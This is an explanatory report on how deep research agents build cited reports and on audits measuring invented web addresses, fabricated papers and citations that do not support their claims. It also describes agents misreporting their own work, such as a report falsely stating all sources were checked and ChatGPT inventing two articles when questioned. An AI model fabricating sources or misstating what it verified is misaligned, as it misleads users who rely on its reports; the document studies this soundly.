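# Fabricated sources and claims in reports from deep research agents

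## What is a deep research agent, and how do citations get into its reports?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches the web and reads pages over many steps, and then writes a long report with citations. Google and OpenAI released the best-known products in late 2024 and early 2025, and Perplexity, Microsoft and Alibaba have built others. People use them to write market analyses, literature reviews and policy briefs, and to research expensive purchases. A run takes minutes, and the report looks like the work of a careful analyst, with headings, figures, names and many links.

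The links are a large part of the appeal because readers can click them to check the report's claims. But some links lead to pages that never existed, and many lead to real pages that do not contain what the report attributes to them. Some reports also misdescribe the search behind them. The steps an agent takes between receiving the question and delivering the report help explain how these errors can happen even when it has access to the web.

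### The research loop

A search-augmented model is the simpler way to connect a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generates text piece by piece) to the web. Software sends the question to a search engine once and places the top results in the model's input, then the model writes a reply. This is quick, but there is no second search to find what the first one missed.

A deep research agent searches in repeated rounds, using what it finds in one round to decide what to look for in the next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientific work, describes an agent that splits the question into smaller queries, retrieves and reads sources, updates its internal state, and continues until it can write a report with sufficient confidence. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) includes this process in its definition, which requires "adaptive planning, and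 iterative tool use". According to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a standard model generates an answer in seconds, while an agent takes minutes to plan, search several sources and iterate.

Researchers divide the loop into stages differently. *Deep Research* (2025), another survey, divides it into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeating cycle of planning, searching and summarising, and treats the final report as the last summary. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its plans, searches, pages read and intermediate notes.

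The machinery can be very plain. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) the agent has three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short excerpt. A fetch returns the content of one page. Searches and fetches together fill a pool of evidence $D$, and the agent then produces the report $r$ from the question $q$ and that pool:

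$$r = f_\theta(q, D)$$

The function $f_\theta$ is the language model, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These parameters hold a great deal of general knowledge, so a sentence in the report can come from them as well as from the pool. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of commercial systems by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, lists this among the basic weaknesses of the design, because it makes it difficult to ensure that the output relies only on the retrieved documents.

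### The products and the models inside them

Google added Deep Research to its Gemini assistant in late 2024, and OpenAI followed with its own agent on 2 February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent built on a version of the o3 model that the company trained on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Each run took 5 to 30 minutes.

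Both companies have since changed the model while keeping the product's name, which makes error rates harder to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI added a cheaper version that ran on o4-mini, and ChatGPT switched users to it automatically once they had used up their allowance for the full version. An auditor who ran many queries after that could have collected reports from two models under one name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports the next change, to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for the o3 and o4-mini research models that outside developers had been using.

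The model that runs deep research now is harder to identify. As of late November 2026, the default is given only as "the latest models" on OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, and users can also pick an older one. A companion page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, lists GPT-6.2 as the latest option in ordinary chat for accounts that have it. Neither page names the model used for deep research, so GPT-6.2 is only a reasonable guess.

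Google's agent has changed about as often. Google's *Deep Research is now available on Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental* announced an early upgrade for subscribers. The agent that Google opened to developers in December 2025 used Gemini 3 Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes its two successors of April 2026, which run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One favours speed, and the other, Max, spends more computation on searching and on refining the report. The sample code in Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, calls that April version. Google gave paying subscribers a newer model in the consumer app on 13 October 2026, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026), but this does not establish which model runs Deep Research there.

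Most audits tested systems of 2025 and early 2026. For OpenAI at least, that means models which no longer run the product by default.

### One sentence, from query to report

An invented example makes the path easier to follow. Suppose a user asks how rural libraries have fared since the pandemic, and the finished report contains this sentence:

> Ingrid Valmark's 2024 survey found that 38% of rural libraries had shortened their opening hours since 2019. (Link: the survey report on the website of the Northern Library Association.)

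The author, the survey, the association and the figure are all inventions.

The agent begins with a plan, perhaps with separate items for funding, staffing and opening hours. In ChatGPT, the user can read and edit this plan before the search starts. The agent then searches for opening hours, and one snippet in the results includes the words "38% of rural branches report shorter hours" before it breaks off. The agent now has what looks like a finding without having opened any pages, and the snippet may leave out the year, the sample or a qualifying clause.

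Next the agent tries to open the promising results, but some are behind a paywall, block automated visitors or have gone offline. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tried to extract the text of pages that commercial systems had listed as sources, their tool returned an error for roughly 15% of the addresses. An agent's browser may fail at a different rate, but the figure gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. If the agent can't open Valmark's survey, it has only the snippet and maybe a newspaper article about the survey, but it can still write the sentence and link to the survey.

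A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Dozens of long web pages plus the agent's own plans and drafts may not fit, so agents compress this material. For example, the prompt for one agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a platform on which people annotate deep research agents, includes a "summary" action. The model condenses the earlier turns, with an instruction to "keep the information you consider important", and the summary replaces the history in later turns. The agent then loses access to anything the summary leaves out unless it fetches the page again.

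Other systems divide the work among several agents. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), several reader agents extract information from sources, an aggregator merges their extracts into a mini-report for each task, an orchestrator decides whether to look further, and a writer produces the final text. By then, Valmark's finding has been reworded at least twice. "38% of the rural libraries that replied" can easily become "38% of the rural libraries". A name can also end up beside the figure from the line below instead of its own.

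In the last step, the writing model turns the notes into a draft. Fluent prose about a survey usually includes an author, a year and a percentage, so the draft tends to include all three even when some are no longer in the notes. Errors can enter at this step or any earlier one.

### How the link gets attached

Nothing so far has produced a link. There are several ways to do that, and they leave room for different errors.

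In the crudest method, the model writes the web address as text, the same way it writes everything else. If the address is in the notes, the model may copy it correctly. If it isn't, the model can generate a plausible one with the association's domain, a publications folder, the year, and a few words of the title. This method does not include checking that the page exists.

Having the model cite sources by identifier prevents most of that. The software gives each retrieved page a number or other identifier, the model writes only the identifier, and the software later replaces it with the stored address. The writer agent in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* works similarly and resolves all identifiers into a single bibliography, so that a reader can trace each claim to its source. If the software builds the bibliography only from its own list of retrieved pages, the bibliography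 cannot include an address that the agent never retrieved. But the model can still write 7 instead of 4, which produces a working link to the wrong page. The method also does not cover books and papers that the report mentions in its text without an identifier.

A structured pointer identifies both the page and the passage on it. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said its agent can cite "specific sentences or passages" but did not describe the format. Structured pointers help most with quotations, because if the software copies the quoted words from the stored page, rather than the model retyping them, the quotation has to be real. The passage may still not support the sentence it is cited for.

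A developer can also leave citations until the draft is finished and have a second program, typically another language model, find a source for each sentence. The writing model then doesn't have to handle citations while drafting. But because the second program looks for a source after the sentence is written, it links to the page that best resembles the sentence, which may not be the page the sentence came from. Even a sentence that the writing model generated from its parameters alone can get a credible-looking link.

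A reader usually cannot tell which method produced a given link, because all of them can end as the same small number or underlined word. The companies' own descriptions do not help much. OpenAI wrote at launch that the ability to explore widely and cite each claim makes the difference between a quick summary and "a well-documented, verified answer". A citation is useful because it tells the reader where to look, but the claim is not verified until someone checks it against the source.

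### How the sentence can go wrong

Suppose somebody does look, and clicks the link behind the Valmark sentence.

The browser may show an error because nobody ever published anything at that address. The source is then fabricated, a term that covers any cited page, paper or quotation that does not exist. The same error can also appear if the survey was online when the agent read it but has since disappeared, which makes the link stale, or if the site blocks the visitor. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs an archived copy, a library catalogue or the agent's trajectory.

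A working link can be worse than a broken one because it reassures readers. Suppose the association's page opens and describes Valmark's survey but doesn't contain the 38% figure. This is called misattribution, where the report cites a real source for a claim that isn't in it. Anyone who only checks whether links load will miss the error.

The agent may still have taken the 38% from another source. If that source is a newspaper article that credits the figure to Valmark, the sentence needs a different link but is otherwise fine. If it is a ministry bulletin about school libraries, the sentence itself is wrong, and a new link will not fix it. The current citation is a misattribution in both cases.

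Zhan and colleagues first compare a claim with the pages it cites. If those pages do not support it, they check every page the agent retrieved. They call the error a "misattribution" if any of the retrieved pages supports the claim, and a "fabrication" if none does. A fabrication in this sense often cites a real page, so a high fabrication rate does not mean that an agent invents many web pages.

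An invented quotation is also a fabricated source, even when the page it is attributed to is real. For example, the report might go on to say that Valmark calls the cuts "a slow closing of the village square". In this example, Valmark and her survey exist and the link works, but she never wrote those words.

Finally, the report might close with a note that all sources were checked. This claim is about the agent's own conduct, so the evidence for it is in the trajectory, and no web page can confirm or refute it. If the trajectory shows that the fetch of Valmark's survey failed and the agent never tried again, the note is false, even if every figure in the report is right. Outsiders often see only part of the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct trajectories from what the products display on screen, because commercial agents generally do not offer structured logs at a reasonable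 cost. Claims that something does not exist, such as "no later survey exists", are also hard to check. They are only as reliable as the search's recall, the share of existing relevant sources that it found, and readers cannot tell from the report's links what the search missed.

### Support, truth and what the percentages count

The Valmark sentence contains five statements that can be checked separately: that she ran a survey, that it dates from 2024, that it covered rural libraries, that 38% of them had shortened their hours, and that the comparison starts in 2019. Auditors typically break a report into such statements, called claims, before comparing it with its sources. If only the percentage is wrong, one auditor may record a failed sentence, while another may record one failed claim out of five.

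The results depend as much on what is counted as on the size of the pieces. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues build two grids for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites. The second marks which sources support it, according to a model judge (a language model that compares the statement with the text of the page). Their example has seven statements, seven citations and five sources. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, is four out of seven, or 57%. In the same answer, only one of the six statements relevant to the question has no support in any of the five sources, so 17% are unsupported.

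An unsupported claim is one that the sources it is checked against do not back. It may still be true. Suppose Valmark's survey did find 38%, but the report links to the association's events calendar by mistake. The claim is true, but the citation does not support it. The same applies when the model produces a correct fact from its parameters and then adds a loosely related link. In either case, the reader cannot know that the claim is true without doing the research again.

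A citation can also be accurate when the claim is false. Suppose Valmark made an arithmetical slip, the real share was 28%, and the report repeats her 38% with a link to the right page. OpenAI conceded in its launch announcement that its agent may struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours, and an agent can cite a rumour accurately. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* defines factual grounding as a relation between the report and the evidence pool, so an agent that fills its pool with bad pages and summarises them carefully can score well on it. A citation check compares a sentence with the page it cites, so it helps establish whether 38% of rural libraries cut their hours only if the page is right.

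## How many of the cited sources do not exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited. They concluded that 3 to 13% of the addresses, depending on the system, had probably never existed. In total, 5 to 18% failed to load, including pages that had existed but had since gone offline.

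In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), a test of research agents on academic survey tasks, a report generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro described a highly accurate system for estimating the number of passengers on a bus from video frames. The report gave a plausible link for this claim, but the address didn't lead to a page, so readers couldn't use it to check whether anyone had built such a system.

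### From a failed link to an invented address

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, and Rao and colleagues extracted the web addresses from existing reports on those tasks by 23 systems. They also put questions from ExpertQA, which has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields, to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search switched on, and collected another 168,021 addresses.

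The paper reports 53,090 addresses from ten systems in the first set, but the counts it lists for those ten add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes systems that the researchers later dropped. They dropped 13 of the 23, including three for which their procedure had classed every address as hallucinated. They took this as a sign that the three systems had not really searched the web, but the paper also describes the load status of those addresses as undefined, so the check itself may have been faulty. The range of 3 to 13% covers only the ten remaining systems.

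To test the link behind the Valmark sentence, a program finds the address in the report by looking for text that starts with "http", then requests the page from the server. The server returns a numerical code, such as 200 for a page that loads, 404 for a page that doesn't exist and 403 for a refused request. The program records a failure if the connection breaks, if the server takes too long or if the code signals any error except 403. It excludes 403 because academic publishers often send that code to automated visitors while showing the page to people.

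The program then looks up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has no copy, Rao and colleagues class the address as hallucinated. They infer this from the missing copy because they could not observe the model producing the address.

### The ten systems compared

The table gives the results on the DeepResearch Bench questions, starting with the highest share of hallucinated addresses.

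| System | Type | Addresses | Failed to load | No archived copy ("hallucinated") | Archived copy (stale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | Search-augmented | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | Search-augmented | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Search-augmented | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
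| GPT-4.1 | Search-augmented | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | Search-augmented | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | Search-augmented | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | Search-augmented | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | Search-augmented | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

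The two agents differ a lot in the share of cited addresses that had no record in the archive, and even more in the number per report. Gemini's agent cited about 113 addresses per question, so an average report contained around 15 with no record. OpenAI's agent cited about 41, of which one or two had no record.

Roughly two thirds of the OpenAI agent's failed links were stale, compared with less than a third of those from Gemini's agent. This suggests that the OpenAI agent had found real pages that later disappeared, or that its search index listed pages already gone. Stale links are common on the web, and Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center count in which a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible.

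Four of OpenAI's search-augmented models have no stale links. Rao and colleagues conclude that every failed address these models cited was made up. That may be right, but the four models together had only about 110 failed addresses. The result could also come from how links are formatted. For instance, if a product adds a tracking tag to the end of its links, a page that has gone offline may no longer match its archived copy and would then be counted as made up.

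### Do agents invent more addresses than simpler systems?

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinate a larger share of the web addresses they cite than search-augmented models do. The pooled rate is 10.7% for the two agents and 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. According to a statistical test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>51</sup>.

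However, Gemini's agent supplies 11,309 of the agents' 15,430 addresses, or 73%, so the pooled figure mostly measures Gemini. Giving each agent equal weight would lower it to 8.4%. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, is below the average of the search-augmented models, and only the two Claude models have lower rates. The tiny probability shows that the two pools of addresses differ, but we can't infer much about deep research agents in general from only two, when one is above the search-augmented average and the other is below it.

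Results are also mixed when comparing products from the same company. Google's agent has almost three times the rate of Google's search-augmented models, while OpenAI's agent has a lower rate than any of OpenAI's search-augmented models.

Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many rounds of searching and writing. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent, ran it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150. The share of links that worked did not fall steadily as the limit rose. With a limit of 2, every link worked for both models. With a limit of 150, 99.2% worked for GPT-5.4 and all of them worked for Claude Opus 4.6. The share dipped at some limits in between, to 92.3% at the lowest.

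So a long search need not produce invented addresses. The gap between Google's and OpenAI's agents may have more to do with how each product attached its links. Rao and colleagues similarly suggest that OpenAI may have restricted its agent to addresses it had visited, but they could not confirm this without access to the company's software.

The headline holds for both agents only when it covers failed links of any kind. Their shares of failed links, 18.5% and 10.1%, are both higher than that of any search-augmented model, and their reports also contain many more links. A reader who checks the links in a report from either agent will therefore find more dead pages, although most of the dead pages in OpenAI's reports probably once existed.

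### Are the true rates higher or lower?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, but their method doesn't justify concluding that the true share of invented addresses is at least that high.

Suppose the library association published Valmark's survey but later took it down, and the Wayback Machine never saved it. The test would class the address as hallucinated even though the agent had read a real page. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, but they list it among the reasons for calling their rates lower bounds, even though it pushes the rates up. The benchmark came out in June 2025 and the audit in April 2026, so pages had months to disappear. The archive's coverage is also uneven, which could affect the benchmark's Chinese questions if the archive saves fewer Chinese pages.

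The researchers also excluded pages that returned a 403 error, which could hide some dead links. To check, they opened 600 ambiguous addresses from the ExpertQA set in a full browser. Of the addresses that had returned a 403, 99.7% belonged to sites that were clearly operating. This is a good reason to exclude them, since doing so hides hardly any dead pages.

The same browser check also found working pages among those the main test counts as failures. Of the pages whose servers had answered with a code meaning "too many requests", 99.1% were live. Of those where the connection had failed, about half were live or blocked. The main test could therefore classify a working page as hallucinated if the archive had no copy.

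Reddit is the clearest case because it aggressively limits automated requests. The benchmark's reports, including those from the ten systems, contain 456 Reddit links, most of them from Gemini's agent. These links could make up as much as 4% of the addresses from Gemini's agent, which is not negligible next to a rate of 13.3%, although Rao and colleagues consider 456 too few to matter among 53,090 addresses.

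The count also misses some invented addresses. Some websites respond to a request for a missing page with their home page, or with an error message that carries the code for success, so an invented address on such a site is counted as a working link. If the archive has saved one of these error pages for an invented address, and the address later fails, it can be counted as stale.

Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. In an appendix, Rao and colleagues more cautiously call their estimates approximate. The range they give for Gemini's agent, 12.7 to 13.9%, covers only chance variation in the sample. The ranking of the two agents is probably more reliable than either percentage, because both answered the same questions and went through the same test. The errors would have to affect Gemini's links far more than OpenAI's to explain the whole gap.

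### Why theology has more dead links than business

In the ExpertQA results, 8.2% of the addresses failed to load, and the rate ranged across academic fields from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The differences between fields are larger for individual models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where it was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

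The figures for the fields count all failed links, without separating stale from hallucinated ones, so they are not good evidence that models invent more sources in some fields than in others. Rao and colleagues nevertheless describe this part of their study as an analysis of fabrication rates. According to the paper's appendix, the addresses came from the lists of pages that the search tools returned, not from the text that the models wrote. A failure therefore most likely means that the page had moved, gone offline or blocked the checker. Medical websites, for example, replace pages as clinical guidelines change.

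These figures also depend on how the auditor treats Reddit links, which made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's URLs. Rao and colleagues counted them as live after spot checks, which gave the model a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

### Links from newer models

The agents in Rao and colleagues' audit date from 2025, and newer models seem to produce fewer dead links. Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models in their research agent on questions from the benchmarks DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. For five Claude models, between 97.2% and 99.2% of links worked, compared with 94.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model.

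Onweller and colleagues did not separate stale links from invented ones, and they counted blocked pages and timeouts as failures. So at most 5.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's links were both invented and dead, and the real share is probably lower. Google's agent of April 2026 runs on the same model, but the company's software may attach links differently, so the result may not apply to the agent. All of these figures describe raw output. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

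Individual reports can also be much worse than the average. *ScholarEval* (2025), which presents a system for evaluating research ideas, examined a report from GPT-4o Search Preview and found that 22% of its links were invalid. Rao and colleagues found 8.8% for the same model across their whole set of questions.

### Invented papers and wrong identifiers

A report can also cite a nonexistent paper without a link, so checking links will miss it. Researchers first measured this problem in models without search. A 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, as described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

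Models without search still invent papers, and the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabricated references in 55.4% of responses, with rates for individual models ranging from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it answered only about half the time. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references on each of 1,000 papers. They found no acceptable match in bibliographic databases for 12.4% of the references when the model used little reasoning and 6.8% when it used a lot. They warn that a missing match does not prove that a paper doesn't exist.

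These results matter for agents because an agent's model can also write a reference from its parameters, though access to search makes this much less common. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) had models answer research questions over several turns of conversation and checked whether each cited work existed with the details given. Without search, 28.1% of the claims from GPT-5.2 in thinking mode failed this check, and with search 6.4% did. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The test used models with search rather than full research agents, so the rates for agents could be different.

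Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) give a smaller but more direct count for an agent in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*. They asked three systems from mid-2025 for literature on eight research projects, and looked up each reference by its DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), then by its link, and finally by its title. Of 641 references, 22 (3%) were fabricated, none of them by ChatGPT Deep Research.

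Wrong details were far more common than invented papers. Across the three systems, 64% of the references cited real papers but had at least one wrong detail, such as the author, year, DOI or link. A reader who checks only the DOI can mistake a real paper for a fabricated one if the DOI is wrong. When Hell and colleagues repeated one project with the newer ChatGPT Pro 5.5, they found no fabricated papers and no wrong details, but one project is not enough to establish a rate.

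Medical studies also found some AI tools that invented no references. *Trust, truth and transparency* examines the references that nine AI models gave for surgical information. Five of the models, including Perplexity's research mode, invented none. Grok 3 did worst, with 34% of its references hallucinated. Some of the invented addresses in the study appeared to belong to the Mayo Clinic. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool invented citations except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine.

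List length may explain part of the disagreement. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of cardiology searches, no tool invented a reference when the researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh place in a list, and nine concerned a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. Deep research reports often cite far more than ten sources, so the absence of invented references in short lists is weak evidence about these reports.

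An agent can also invent sources after delivering a list of real ones, so a check of the list alone would miss them. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, researchers had ChatGPT Deep Research find articles on dental implants in PubMed, a database of medical literature. It reported 13 eligible articles, but its table listed only 11, all real and traceable by DOI. When the researchers asked about the missing two, ChatGPT made up two articles.

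## How often does a real source fail to support the claim that cites it?

Readers are much more likely to encounter a real page that doesn't support the claim than an invented page. Onweller and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that almost all the links worked, but the linked page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Auditors of commercial agents have reported that 39% to 90% of citations support their claims. Some of that range reflects real differences between products, but the questions, the dates and what the auditors chose to count also matter a great deal.

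### Checking a report claim by claim

After splitting a report into claims, auditors usually pair each claim with its links, fetch the linked pages, and have a model judge whether each page supports the claim. Checking by hand is rarely practical because a single report can contain more than a hundred pairs.

Du and colleagues built an early version of this method, called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), into DeepResearch Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists each statement in a report with the URL cited for it. If several statements express the same fact and cite the same page, it keeps only one. A tool then extracts the text of each page, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labels each statement-page pair "support" or "not support". On a sample of 100 pairs, its labels matched those of human annotators more than 90% of the time.

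The formula for citation accuracy appears in full in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which reuses the measure:

$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tasks, $N_{u,t}$ is the number of distinct pairs in the report on task $t$, and $N_{s,t}$ is the number of those pairs that are supported. Every report has equal weight. If 8 of 10 pairs are supported in a short report and 50 of 100 in a long one, the score is 65%, although only 53% of all the pairs are supported.

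Du and colleagues collected reports from four commercial agents in April and early May 2025:

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported pairs per report | Unsupported pairs per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |

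The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate, because both are averages over reports. The percentage alone can mislead. Gemini's agent was more accurate than OpenAI's, but a reader would still find about twice as many unsupported pairs in its reports.

Search-augmented models had both the best and the worst scores in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.0%, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 39.4%. Rao and colleagues give FACT's range as 78 to 94%, but three of Perplexity's search models scored below 78%.

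FACT covers only statements that come with a link, so an agent could earn a high score by linking its safest statements and leaving the doubtful ones without links. It also has only two verdicts, so it can't record that a page supports half of a claim. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, allows for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. A page that fails to open does not count as a contradiction. Under that prompt, the judge also gives separate verdicts on the citation and on whether the claim is true.

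### How DeepTRACE includes claims without links

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce and Microsoft presented DeepTRACE at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. DeepTRACE uses two matrices that cover every source an answer lists, including any that no statement cites. In the citation matrix $C$, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the support matrix $S$, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$ and 0 otherwise.

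In the paper's small example, the statements and sources match up as follows:

| Statement | Sources it cites | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | No, and neither does any other source |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No, but another source does |
| 7 | None | No citation, but at least one source supports it |

Citation accuracy is the number of cells with a 1 in both matrices, divided by the number of citations:

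$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

Dividing the same four cells by the number of supporting pairs, cited or not, gives what the authors call citation thoroughness:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%$$

A thorough answer cites every listed source that supports a statement. This standard is demanding because a reader may need only one good source. For example, statement 1 correctly cites source 1 but is not fully thorough because it omits source 4, which also supports it.

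The rate of unsupported statements excludes statements that don't help answer the question, such as pleasantries and introductory remarks. Here six statements remain, and only statement 3 lacks support, so the rate is 1/6.

Statement 6, a misattribution, lowers citation accuracy without adding to the unsupported statements, because another listed source supports it.

### DeepTRACE's results by system

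Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search engines and research agents. Of these, 168 were debate questions from the website ProCon, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. Specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. The researchers used scripts to operate the products through their websites, and used GPT-5 to judge whether sources supported claims, around 80,000 times in all. The results describe the products as of 27 August 2025.

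| Agent | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements | Statements per answer | Citations per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 141.6 | 1.4 |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 52.7 | 0.8 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% | 30.1 | 0.2 |
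| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% | 23.9 | 0.2 |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% | 39.1 | 1.7 |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40 to 80%. The lower end probably refers to Gemini, whose accuracy is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. A later version added ARI, a second research product from You.com, at 39.3%.

OpenAI's agent did best on citation accuracy here but had come last of the four agents in FACT. It scored 78.0% in FACT and 79.1% here, while Perplexity's score fell from 90.2% to 58.0% and Gemini's from 81.4% to 50.3%. The products may have changed between spring and August, and debate questions may be harder to source than the research tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The two teams also used different judges, so a buyer can't learn much from either ranking about which agent cites best. Rao and colleagues describe a third benchmark, DRACO, with 100 tasks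 drawn from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality, which may not match the share of its citations that were supported.

DeepTRACE also lets readers compare a company's research agent with its quick search. Perplexity's agent had higher citation accuracy than its quick search (58.0% against 49.0%), but also a higher share of unsupported statements (97.5% against 31.6%). You.com had the same pattern. Citation accuracy covers only citations, while the share of unsupported statements covers every relevant statement, so an agent can do better on accuracy and worse on support if it cites a few things fairly well and writes many more without support.

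### What could produce a rate of 97.5%?

Taken at face value, the 97.5% figure for Perplexity's agent means that the sources it listed supported almost nothing relevant that it wrote. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues attribute the figure to verbose answers, citations spread over loosely relevant sources, and heavy reliance on the first pages retrieved. Those habits would raise the rate, but 97.5% is hard to accept given the other numbers in the table.

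Perplexity's answers averaged 30.1 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer. With an accuracy of 58.0%, three or four of those citations led to a supporting source. But only 22.5% of the statements, about seven per answer, counted as relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support, five out of six answers would contain no supported relevant statement, and nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge had marked irrelevant. Averages over many answers don't combine exactly, but this is a very odd result, because the irrelevant category was meant for greetings and introductory remarks.

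The judge may have applied the relevance label badly to long reports. It labeled 82.0% of the statements from Perplexity's quick search as relevant, compared with 22.5% from Perplexity's research agent and 12.4% from Gemini's. Background sections and definitions could easily look irrelevant to a judge that had only the original question to compare them with. If the judge discarded the well-sourced background and kept the agent's own conclusions, a very high share of the remaining statements would be unsupported.

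Missing pages could also explain how a moderate citation accuracy can accompany a very high rate of unsupported statements. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded sources whose text their tool could not extract. A statement that rests on an excluded page may then count as unsupported, while the citation to that page may drop out of the accuracy calculation. However, the tool failed on only about 15% of addresses overall, so it would have had to fail far more often on the addresses Perplexity cited.

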